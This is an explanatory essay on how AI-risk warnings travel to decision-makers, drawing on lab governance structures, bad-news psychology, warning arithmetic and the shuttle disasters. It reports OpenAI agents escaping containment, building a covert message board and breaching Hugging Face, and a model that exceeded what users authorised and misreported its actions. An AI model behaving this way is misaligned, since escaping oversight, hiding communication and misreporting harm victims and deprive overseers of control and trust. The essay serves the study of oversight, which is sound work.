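# How unwelcome warnings about AI capabilities reach decision-makers

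## What a threat assessment is and who receives it

Companies that build advanced AI models employ people to look for the harm those models could do, and their findings can be expensive for the company. In September 2026, researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, raised concerns about a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the model gave up on tasks less readily than earlier models, but fell short at staying within what the user had authorised and at telling the user what it had done. OpenAI held the model back, though the timing was awkward. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and that OpenAI's annual conference for software developers opened the same Tuesday with a speech by its chief executive, Sam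 Altman.

The researchers had a threat assessment, which is a judgement that an AI system, or someone using one, could cause a stated harm, with some estimate of how likely the harm is. An assessment in a test log becomes a warning when somebody delivers it to a person so that the person will act on it. A warning is unwelcome when acting on it would mean delay, lost revenue, embarrassment or admitting an error for the recipient. Many unwelcome warnings are also wrong. A decision-maker is a person or body able to stop, delay, restrict or report the activity in question. Many people who receive warnings can do none of these things. A channel is an established route from the finder to the decision-maker, with a known recipient and rules about what the recipient must do, so it does not include a worried message to a manager who may or may not pass it on.

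### Capability, intent and behaviour

Some warnings concern what a model can do. OpenAI's testers ask whether a model could give real help to a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological weapon. Such a warning can apply even if nobody has tried this. Other warnings concern what a user intends. CBS News mentions a group with links to Iran that tried to get targeting recommendations against US naval forces from Anthropic's model Claude. The evidence for this kind of warning is what the user typed, and the model may have no unusual capabilities. A warning can also concern a model that misbehaves without being asked to, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

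The distinction matters because different people hold the evidence for each kind of threat, and each kind needs a different remedy. Testers find capabilities, and the usual response is a delay or stronger safeguards. The staff who monitor usage find bad intentions, and can close an account or call the police. Stray behaviour shows up in the records of what a model did, and calls for retraining or tighter containment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, also separates safeguards against a malicious user from those against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' or users' wishes. Capability still matters in every case, since a model too weak to break into anything does little damage when it strays.

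### Warnings and their neighbours

An incident report describes harm that has already happened, so a government that collected only incident reports would learn of each danger after it had hurt someone. A whistleblower's disclosure alleges that someone broke a rule, and the law protects some whistleblowers. A forecast gives the likelihood of an event without calling for action, and public advocacy tries to change opinion or policy without addressing a particular decision-maker. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, treats whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and adverse event reporting as separate instruments. It also argues that policy should rest on prediction and testing as well as observed harms.

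A single document can fit more than one of these categories. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident, which is also a warning because OpenAI addressed its lessons to the whole industry and urged other developers to strengthen their containment and monitoring. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both Anthropic and OpenAI, said publicly that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that the leading companies were doing too little about it. That statement was both a forecast and advocacy. It would also have been a warning if Coxon had sent it to a board committee with a request to halt a particular training run.

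### When a warning counts as accurate

Whether the harm occurred is a poor test of a warning, though people tend to judge by it. If a safety team tells its chief executive that there is a 10% chance of a given harm within the year, and the harm does not occur, the team was not wrong, because it gave a 90% chance of that outcome. A false alarm, by contrast, is a warning about a threat that did not exist, as when a tester reports that a model can do something dangerous and a closer look shows that the test was faulty.

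Readers can hardly judge a single warning of this sort, but they can check a series of them for calibration. If a team is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events to which it gives a 10% chance should occur. Suppose the team gives a 10% chance to each of ten unrelated harms. The table shows the probability of each number of harms occurring if the team were right, if it exaggerated tenfold (the true chance is 1%), and if it understated the danger (the true chance is 30%).

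| Harms that occur, out of ten | True chance 10% | True chance 1% | True chance 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 90% | 3% |
| One | 39% | 9% | 12% |
| Two | 19% | under 1% | 23% |
| Three or more | 7% | under 1% | 62% |

A perfectly calibrated team would see no harm follow ten warnings about a third of the time. A clean record over ten warnings is therefore only weak evidence of exaggeration, favouring the tenfold exaggerator by about 2.6 to one (90% against 35%). Three or more harms would be stronger evidence in the other direction, at nearly nine to one. A hundred warnings with no harm would nearly settle the matter, because a calibrated team would have such a record less than once in 30,000 tries.

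Nobody has a hundred comparable warnings about frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The harms are also usually related, since one flaw in one model can cause several of them. Acting on a warning also prevents anyone from testing it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody will find out what that version would have done if the public had used it. Many assessments give no number, or give one that isn't tied to an event. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), an interview from National Public Radio, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner rated her worry about present AI systems "around a 4" on a scale of one to ten. That was a fair answer to the interviewer's question, but no later event could show that the right answer was 2.

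A decision-maker can reasonably act on a warning without believing that the harm will probably happen. The action threshold is the probability of harm above which acting costs less, on average, than waiting. If a delay costs $10 million and would reliably prevent a loss of $1 billion, the threshold is 1%, so a 10% warning justifies the delay. A chief executive who acts on ten such warnings can expect about nine of the delays to turn out to be unnecessary, but each decision was still right because the probability of harm was above the threshold.

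Hindsight bias makes warnings harder to judge, because people who know how something turned out overrate how predictable it was. In the report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concedes that, looking back, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That may well be true, but judging the people who saw those signals requires knowing what other alerts they received in the same weeks and how many of those came to nothing. When things turn out well, a careful 10% estimate of the risk looks like panic in retrospect. The best protection is a dated note, written beforehand, that records the evidence, the event in question and its estimated probability.

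### Evaluations and safety frameworks

Most assessments of capability begin as evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model in scope before release and decides in advance which scores would suggest a dangerous level of ability. It can follow these with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out harmful behaviour. For the automated tests, OpenAI uses a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and gives it the best available tools, to learn what a determined attacker could extract. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

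OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, explains that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score on them does not establish that the model has it. OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated a model as having reached the threshold for a dangerous capability because it could not rule that capability out. A less cautious recipient could respond to the same score by asking for more tests, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the request came from rigour or from reluctance to act.

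A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's has two levels. A model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards. The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal companion document has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so it would cover a threat that might kill 200 people, while the framework would not.

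It is doubtful how much such frameworks bind anyone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All twelve companies earned less than a quarter of the marks for defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. It was also frequently unclear who had the final decision or a veto. These grades are for documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework, but an employee with bad news still needs to know who should receive it.

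### Who can act

Inside a company, the power to act rises with rank. A team lead can usually stop a test or assign people to a problem, and a security chief can cut off network access. Holding back a product generally takes the chief executive, or a board willing to overrule the chief executive. Outside the company, regulators can demand documents and impose fines, police can deal with a dangerous user in person, and ministers can change the rules for everybody. None of them can do the others' work, so a safety researcher who can assess a biology test still needs the police to visit a user.

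At OpenAI, the first formal recipient of a capability finding is the Safety Advisory Group, a body of internal leaders. The chief executive or a designate appoints its chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. The group approves the descriptions of how a harm could come about, decides whether a borderline model falls under the framework, and can ask for further tests, but it only makes recommendations about release. The chief executive or the designate makes the final decision, accepts any remaining risk, and may decide without the group's participation. There is also some dispute about the supply of findings to the group. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

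The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and has much stronger powers. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's corporate restructuring in return for several commitments. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend meetings of the for-profit company's board but may not be a member of it. In The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter described the committee's power more mildly, saying its four members can "request delays", and declined to say whether it had ever halted or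 altered a release. The committee gets at least some of its information from the people it oversees, because OpenAI's leadership briefs it on the evaluations of major models, but it can also require reports of its own.

Anthropic's best-known safety body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, works quite differently. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board but has no vote on other shareholder business, where the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes. Anthropic describes the Trust's other role as advising the board and leadership on benefits and risks. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its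 S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. Mowshowitz calls it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems fair. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose two members, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, are the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. An employee worried about next week's launch would do better to approach the committee, because the trustees could only offer advice or start replacing directors.

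## How warnings are lost between the finder and the decision-maker

Few people who find something wrong with a model can take it straight to a board committee. A tester tells a team lead, the team lead tells a director, and the director may not raise it with someone who can hold back a release. The warning can stop at any of these people, or reach the decision-maker in a form that no longer calls for action. Either way, the decision-maker never considers what the tester found, which is a different failure from hearing a warning and giving it too little weight.

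### Reluctance to pass on bad news

The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes a 1970 experiment in which psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested whether people avoid delivering bad news simply because it is bad. They recruited people to compare deodorants, and during the task each participant overheard that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home immediately for either very good or very bad news. Lester then walked in. Nine participants gave him the full good message at once, but only two gave him the full bad one. People in the bad-news group more often told him to phone home without saying whether the news was good or bad, and they took longer to tell him. Both groups felt equally responsible for telling him. Rosen and Tesser called this the mum effect, short for keeping mum about undesirable messages.

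"On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information: The MUM Effect" (Rosen and Tesser, 1970) describes an experiment in which participants were asked to tell a man named Glen Lester to phone home for news. They were less likely to tell him what kind of news it was when it was bad. The omission did Lester little harm, since he would phone home anyway. But a chief executive who hears only that the safety team has "some feedback" on a model does not learn that the launch is in question.

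The finding that people hesitate to share bad news has held up fairly well. In *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008), 165 people took part in live sessions where one person gave a close friend or a stranger a good or bad score on a phony test. People reporting bad scores waited longer before speaking, and friendship made no clear difference. Some of them also questioned whether the test was valid, which nobody reporting a good score did. A tester who presents an alarming result along with several reasons to distrust the test may be doing the same thing, though the reasons may also be sound. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes a field test in which psychologists left postcards on public transport in five European cities, as if they had been lost. Finders returned more cards with good news than with bad news, but only when the message was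 important, and not in Madrid.

Psychologists disagree about why people hesitate to deliver bad news. In an experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson, people were slow to give bad test results when they believed the test-taker could see them, but not when they believed they were out of sight, which suggests they were worried about how they would come across. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine telling a close friend an exam result. Their reluctance averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale for a fail and 2.27 for a pass, and fear of upsetting the friend predicted it far better than fear of blame. Because these conversations were imagined, they are weaker evidence about behaviour. The motive matters in practice because an anonymous reporting form protects an employee who is afraid of looking bad, but does much less for one who doesn't want to ruin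 a colleague's launch.

Rank probably makes the reluctance worse. Bisel, Messersmith and Kelley (2012), in *Supervisor-Subordinate Communication*, argue that employees have to protect their boss's public image as well as their own, so they respond to a bad decision with silence or vagueness. They did not test these propositions, but they cite research in which deferential employees got better ratings and more pay. The Decision Lab describes a survey by Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani of more than 300 employees at a public utility. Those who trusted their supervisor reported distorting information less, and those unsure what their job required reported distorting it more.

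Sometimes the reluctance spreads until most of a workforce knows of a problem and keeps it from management. *Organizational Silence* (2000), a theoretical paper by Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, traces this silence to managers who fear criticism and who believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and set up no way for objections to reach them. Employees talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous. The silence can outlast the manager who caused it, because new employees learn from longer-serving ones not to speak up.

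According to NYU Stern, Morrison and others found in a laboratory experiment and two surveys that feeling powerless was a key factor in employees' silence, but mattered much less when employees thought their supervisor was open to input. Three safety staff dismissed by OpenAI wrote in October 2026 that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI says the three had mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders can hardly check whether the remaining staff are afraid, because a lack of warnings could also mean that they have nothing to report.

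### Softening in summaries

Executives read summaries because they don't have time to read every test log, and each summary gives its writer a chance to make the news sound better. Some writers do this on purpose, and others may do it without noticing. Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974) describe an experiment in which people read arguments for and against lowering the voting age, expecting to use them in a speech to a group that held one of those views. A week later, they remembered the arguments that suited the group better than those that didn't. A manager preparing slides for an executive who is keen to launch could forget the awkward results in the same way.

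Suppose a tester writes that a model completed seven of the ten steps in a dangerous task, that nobody has tried the other three, and that there is a 10% chance of serious misuse within the year. A director's slide might read "partial capability, further testing planned". That summary is accurate, but it omits the probability and gives no reason to delay.

Even a summary that includes a probability can mislead. If four people in turn each halve the stated probability because the person below them seems a bit excitable, 10% becomes about 0.6%. If the threshold for action is 1%, the executive who receives the final version would be right to go ahead based on that figure, even though the original estimate would have justified stopping. Attaching the tester's own words to the summary takes little effort and helps guard against this.

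### Filing under the wrong category

The category on a report determines who reads it, how soon, and what they try to find out. If someone files a model's attempt to bypass a restriction as a software fault, engineers will repair the software, and nobody has to ask why the model made the attempt. The warning can be lost even though the finder reported the attempt and the engineers did their job. The loss is hard to spot afterwards because the ticket is marked as fixed.

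Warnings about unfamiliar behaviour are the most likely to be misdirected, because no category exists for it yet. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that the behaviour of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a computer terminal, does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Recognising it can take specialists from several teams. An employee who has to choose one of those teams from a menu may well choose the wrong one.

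### Diffusion of responsibility

When several people see the same problem, each can assume that somebody else is dealing with it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), participants heard a person in another room who seemed to be having a seizure. Pan (2026) recounts that 85% of those who thought nobody else could hear intervened, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could.

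A victim may not be much worse off when bystanders leave helping to one another. If five people each independently have a 31% chance of helping, there is an 84% chance that at least one will. The risk is greater in a company, because perhaps only one of the five people who notice a misbehaving model has the authority to stop it. If that person leaves it to the others, the others' concern won't stop the model.

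AI agents working in teams show a similar pattern. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked five of Anthropic's Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. The work was done either by one agent alone or by a team of a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the detection rate of the team's programs was on average 59 percentage points lower than that of the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two.

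Agents in teams kept to their own pieces of the program. They were less likely than lone agents to run the whole program on real data, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients, and they were less likely to fix the problem when they did. Across the five models, the lone agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to about 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviours. That is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility on this task, though a statistical adjustment can't prove the cause. Also, the behaviours were labelled by another Claude model, which knew how each run had turned out before it read the transcripts. On a second task, building a news recommender, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

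Requiring coders to escalate safety concerns to the project manager did not reliably close the gap, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. One likely reason is that an agent that never runs the whole program has nothing to escalate. Making one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, worked better. It raised the average share of cases caught by 26 percentage points, or 32 when the manager also wrote a safety specification, although results with the lead alone varied across models. These results are weak evidence about human employees, but they are directly relevant to companies that give testing work to teams of agents.

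### The arithmetic of layers

A company can lose most of its true warnings even if every manager is a decent judge. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares organisations in which a project needs approval at every level with organisations in which any one person can approve it. The first kind accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. The same reasoning applies to warnings that need approval at every level.

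Suppose four managers stand between a tester and the chief executive. Each passes on a true warning with probability 0.7 and a false alarm with probability 0.2. If they judge independently, a true warning has about a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of getting past all four, and a false alarm has a 0.16% chance (0.2⁴).

A company could add a direct route to the chief executive, such as a reporting line to a safety officer, that passes 50% of true warnings and 20% of false alarms. The chance that both routes block a true warning is then 0.76 × 0.5, or 38%, so 62% of true warnings arrive, along with about 20% of false alarms. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 100 warnings from employees, of which 10 are true.

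| Arrangement | True warnings that arrive | False alarms that arrive | Number that arrive out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four managers | 24% | 0.16% | 2.4 true, 0.1 false |
| Two managers | 49% | 4% | 4.9 true, 3.6 false |
| One manager | 70% | 20% | 7 true, 18 false |
| Four managers and a direct route | 62% | 20% | 6.2 true, 18.1 false |

With four managers and no direct route, about 94% of the warnings that reach the chief executive are true, but three-quarters of the real threats are never reported to them. Opening a direct route brings 3.8 more true warnings and 18 more false alarms, and three-quarters of the warnings that arrive are then false. This is worthwhile if missing a real threat is more than about five times as bad as looking into a false alarm, which is surely the case for the disasters that safety frameworks cover. The calculation assumes that the chief executive keeps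 reading carefully after a long run of false alarms.

Removing two managers would be an improvement with fewer false alarms, since it would double the share of true warnings that arrive and let through only 4% of the false ones. A single manager would do better than four managers and the direct route together. The direct route in this example is worse at separating true warnings from false ones than any of the managers, and its main value is that none of them can block it.

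Real managers' judgments are correlated because they share deadlines, training and a boss. If all four always agreed, the chain would work like a single manager and pass 70% of true warnings and 20% of false alarms. If they agreed as a block half the time and judged independently the rest of the time, it would pass 47% and 10%. Correlation therefore appears to help the tester, because more true warnings get through, though more false alarms do too.

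Repeating a warning helps less when managers share a blind spot. If they judge independently and afresh each time, a tester who raises the same true warning five times has about a 75% chance of getting it through at least once. If they share a blind spot, perhaps about a kind of behaviour none of them has seen before, the fifth attempt fails for the same reason as the first. A direct route then helps only if the person at the end of it would accept some true warnings that the managers would reject. An independent reader would raise the share of true warnings that arrive from 70% to 85%, but would also let through more false alarms.

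### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem more than six weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report. The entries on who could have acted and on the mechanism are partly inference, because OpenAI does not say who had the authority to stop each run.

| Date | Event | Who knew | Who could have acted | Mechanism that fits |
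|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent uses an improvised message board, and there are cases of forbidden internet access | An internal team | That team, or whoever ran the work | Diffusion of responsibility or wrong category |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation | Responders and on-call staff | On-call staff, who advise that the run need not stop | Wrong category |
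| 5 July | Responders find that agents have compromised an internal service at administrator level | Incident responders | Responders, who take the service offline | Wrong category |
| 6 July | Leaders responsible for incident detection and response are unaware of the message board and its significance | Responders, since 27 June | The leaders, if they had known | Softening or silence |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | Nobody without a new finding | None, since nobody detected it |
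| 19 July | A second monitoring alert leads back to the same evaluation | Security staff | Security staff, who block the evaluation by 20 July | None, since the warning gets through |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident | The public | Other developers and governments | None |

The entry for May is the least certain, since OpenAI names neither the team nor anyone it told. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs, but missing a sign and failing to act on it are separate failures. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff missed very little. The monitoring tool worked, and responders established that agents were using a message board they had built. The on-call staff then advised that the run could continue, so this was partly a case of discounting. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, but a cybersecurity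 evaluation makes agents do alarming things by design, and the staff may have taken the activity for part of the test. The finding also seems to have gone no further up.

On 5 July, staff responded quickly and handled the incident competently as a security breach. They shut down the compromised service, tightened access to its replacement and told the software's developer about the flaw. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. Security teams are trained to find out how an intruder got in and to close the gap. Apparently nobody with the power to keep the evaluations switched off asked why the agents had tried to get out, or whether they would try again.

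OpenAI writes that on 6 July, nine days after responders had identified the message board, neither its existence nor the significance of the agents' messages was apparent to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. This is the strongest evidence of a transmission failure. Those leaders were not necessarily the chief executive or the board of directors. Perhaps nobody mentioned the message board to them, or perhaps it appeared in a summary as a minor detail. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone was afraid to speak, so the mum effect has less support here than these more ordinary explanations. Two employees' e-mails about monitoring, described in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, had reached top executives months before, so those warnings failed for a different reason.

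OpenAI learned of the intrusion indirectly. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. After the alert of 19 July, the two companies compared evidence and found that they were probably investigating the same incident. A public statement followed two days after the alert. By then there was a known victim, and everyone recognises an attack on another company as an incident.

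*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) is a stronger claim than OpenAI's concession that it could have responded earlier. Summaries can strengthen a finding as well as weaken it. The stronger claim is plausible. If OpenAI had kept its cybersecurity evaluations switched off after 6 July, the agents in them would not have been running on 8 July. Action in May might have done more, because the model mainly responsible was trained while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. But closing the known gaps did not contain the agents for long, and a short pause might only have delayed the intrusion.

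The concession itself also warrants caution. OpenAI was under investigation when it published the report, and Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena that week. Admitting fault is damaging in that position, which makes the admission more believable, but the company also had an interest in admitting no more than it had to. The review by the outside groups METR and Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13 July, so it does not establish what happened to the findings of May and June. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff received and rightly dismissed.

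That missing number matters a great deal for whether the on-call staff should have stopped the run on 27 June, but much less for whether they should have told somebody senior. Stopping an evaluation loses days of work, while messaging the head of incident response takes a few minutes, so a far lower probability of harm justifies the message. Agents that had built their own means of communication and were using it to move through the company's network surely justified one, even without hindsight. OpenAI now says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But staff did get an alert on 27 June, so earlier alerts will help only if the new escalation rules OpenAI has promised also work.

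### The image requests before the loss of Columbia

In January 2003, after a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch, NASA engineers wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit so that they could judge the damage. In its report later that year, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for images, none of which succeeded. The engineers assessing the damage sent theirs through their own engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, and managers took this as a sign that the images were not essential. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, looked for someone with a formal requirement for images, found nobody, and ended the effort to get them. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, drafted an e-mail that called the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but did not send it. Columbia broke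 up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

The NASA engineers' warning was also softened and misfiled. A slide summarising their analysis had a reassuring title about the test data, and a line near the bottom said the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in those tests. Managers had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem to deal with between flights. The engineers were in a harder position than OpenAI's responders, who already had their evidence on 27 June. NASA's engineers suspected serious damage but needed images to show it. By refusing the request for images, managers prevented them from producing evidence that might have changed the managers' minds.

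## Why executives discount warnings that do arrive

Unlike Rocha, who never sent his e-mail, two OpenAI employees e-mailed their concerns to top executives, but the tests they were worried about went ahead. The executives discounted the warnings, treating them as less serious than the wording implied. Discounting a warning is often a mistake, but not always. An executive who reads that a model could be catastrophic and carries on may be avoiding bad news, or may know that the writer says this about every model.

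### When discounting is rational

Acting is worthwhile, on average, if p × L > C, where p is the probability of harm, L is the loss that acting would avert, and C is the cost of acting. This means p must exceed C/L, the action threshold. The tone of a warning matters only if it gives the reader information about p or L.

Bayes' rule gives the value of p after a warning. Suppose 2% of models have some dangerous tendency, and a safety team issues warnings for 80% of the models that have it (its hit rate) and 10% of those that don't (its false-alarm rate). Among 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and the team issues warnings for 16 of them and for 98 of the 980 harmless ones. So 16 of its 114 warnings, or 14%, are correct. The table compares this team with one that warns more readily, with L at $1 billion and C at $50 million, which makes the threshold 5%.

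| | Careful team | Excitable team |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 40% |
| True warnings per 1,000 models | 16 | 16 |
| False warnings per 1,000 models | 98 | 392 |
| Chance that a warning is right | 14% | 4% |
| Average loss averted by acting | $140 million | $39 million |
| Cost of acting | $50 million | $50 million |

An executive should act on a team's warning only if the team's false-alarm rate is below the break-even point of about 31%, so identical e-mails from two teams can call for different responses. There have been so few comparable warnings about frontier models that the executive has to guess a team's rate, and it is easy to guess that it is above 31%, because that justifies ignoring the warning.

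Even when an executive can reasonably refuse to delay a launch over the excitable team's warning, it can be unreasonable not to investigate further, because that is usually cheaper than a delay. Suppose a second test has the careful team's error rates and errs independently of the first. If it also gives a warning, p rises from 4% to about 25%, and if it comes back clear, p falls to about 0.9%. Either result is enough to decide whether to delay. With the figures in the table, the second test is worth up to $25 million.

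The rule also doesn't specify whose losses to count. If the company would bear only a fifth of the $1 billion loss, and its executives count only that fifth, their threshold rises from 5% to 25% and they will reject the careful team's warning too. Their calculation is correct for shareholders but leaves out the $800 million that others would lose.

### Deadlines and unwelcome evidence

Motivated reasoning means reaching the conclusion one wants by examining unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed this with a fake medical test in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). Participants dipped a strip of paper in their own saliva to check for an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour, and the experimenters had told some participants that this would be good news and others that it would be bad. Those who got bad news took longer to accept the result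 and repeated the test more often.

Repeating a test is good practice if people do it whatever the result. If a company repeats a test only after bad results, and accepts the first good one, it becomes more likely to miss a real threat with each rerun. A test that catches 80% of real threats will flag a dangerous model three times in a row only 51% of the time, assuming independent errors. The best check is to ask whether anyone would have wanted the rerun if the first result had been good.

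A deadline makes executives more likely to discount a warning, because acting on it could mean a delay. The presidential commission on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger described such a case from January 1986. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, one of them told the head of engineering to think like a manager, and the company withdrew its objection. The shuttle broke up the next morning, killing all seven astronauts. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. Demanding proof of harm amounts to acting on a warning only when the probability of harm is near 100%.

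In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes the usual reading of that evening, that the managers knowingly traded safety for the schedule. She argues that they had gradually come to accept damage to the seals as normal over earlier flights, and that the engineers' charts fell short of the standard NASA ordinarily demanded. If Vaughan is right, removing the deadline would not have been enough to make them heed the warning. A company that has watched its models break small rules for a year without consequences is in a similar position.

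### The deaf effect

Managers sometimes receive bad news about a software project and carry on regardless, which Michael Cuellar, Mark Keil and Roy Johnson call the deaf effect in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006). They ran a laboratory experiment in which participants decided whether to continue a software project after someone reported serious trouble with it. When the researchers made that person more credible, participants treated the report as more relevant, saw more risk in the project and were less willing to continue.

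It can be rational to give more weight to warnings from a credible source. Under Bayes' rule, a warning should count for more when its source has a better ratio of hits to false alarms. But recipients sometimes judge credibility by something unrelated to accuracy. In *Collaborative Partner or Opponent* (2016), Arno Nuijten, Mark Keil and Harry Commandeur found that decision-makers were more likely to ignore a messenger they saw as an opponent than one they saw as a partner. An opponent may well exaggerate, but auditors and safety testers have to oppose some launches to do their jobs. If each objection makes a tester look more like an opponent, executives will listen least to the testers who have found the most problems.

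These experiments used invented projects, and participants had no bonus or stock-market listing at stake. Real executives have more to lose, which probably makes the effect stronger, but they can also question the messenger and look at the evidence, which participants could hardly do.

### Fatigue after false alarms

People learn how reliable an alarm is and respond accordingly. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) gave participants a task with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so they answered a 25% alarm roughly a quarter of the time. Matching is a mistake, though it feels sensible. If the threshold for acting is a 5% chance that a warning is right, an executive should act on every warning with a 14% chance. An executive who acts on only 14% of them, chosen more or less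 at random, will ignore about 86% of the real threats.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, provides evidence of this outside the laboratory by comparing American tornado warnings with casualties. Where the local share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected. The data could not show what residents were thinking, but fatigue from false alarms is the natural explanation.

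Adding probabilities to warnings may do more to preserve executives' trust than sending fewer warnings. In a study by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants used frost forecasts to decide whether to salt roads. Modest changes in the number of false alarms had little effect on the quality of their decisions, but adding the probability of frost improved both their decisions and their trust in the forecast. Stating a probability also lets the writer send a weak warning without overstating it.

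### Rank in place of evidence

Executives who cannot judge a technical dispute themselves tend to decide by who is speaking. During Columbia's last flight, shuttle managers were reassured by Calvin Schomburg, a senior engineer whom they regarded as the authority on the shuttle's heat protection. Schomburg did not expect the foam strike to endanger the flight. But he was an expert on the heat-resistant tiles, and the foam had hit the wing's leading edge, which was made of a different material.

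In an AI company, the person who knows most about a particular result may be a junior tester who spent three weeks reading one model's transcripts. Rank is a poor guide to who has studied a given result that closely, though it is some evidence of good judgment, since people often gain it by being right and a senior researcher has seen more false alarms.

### Signals, noise and inevitable failure

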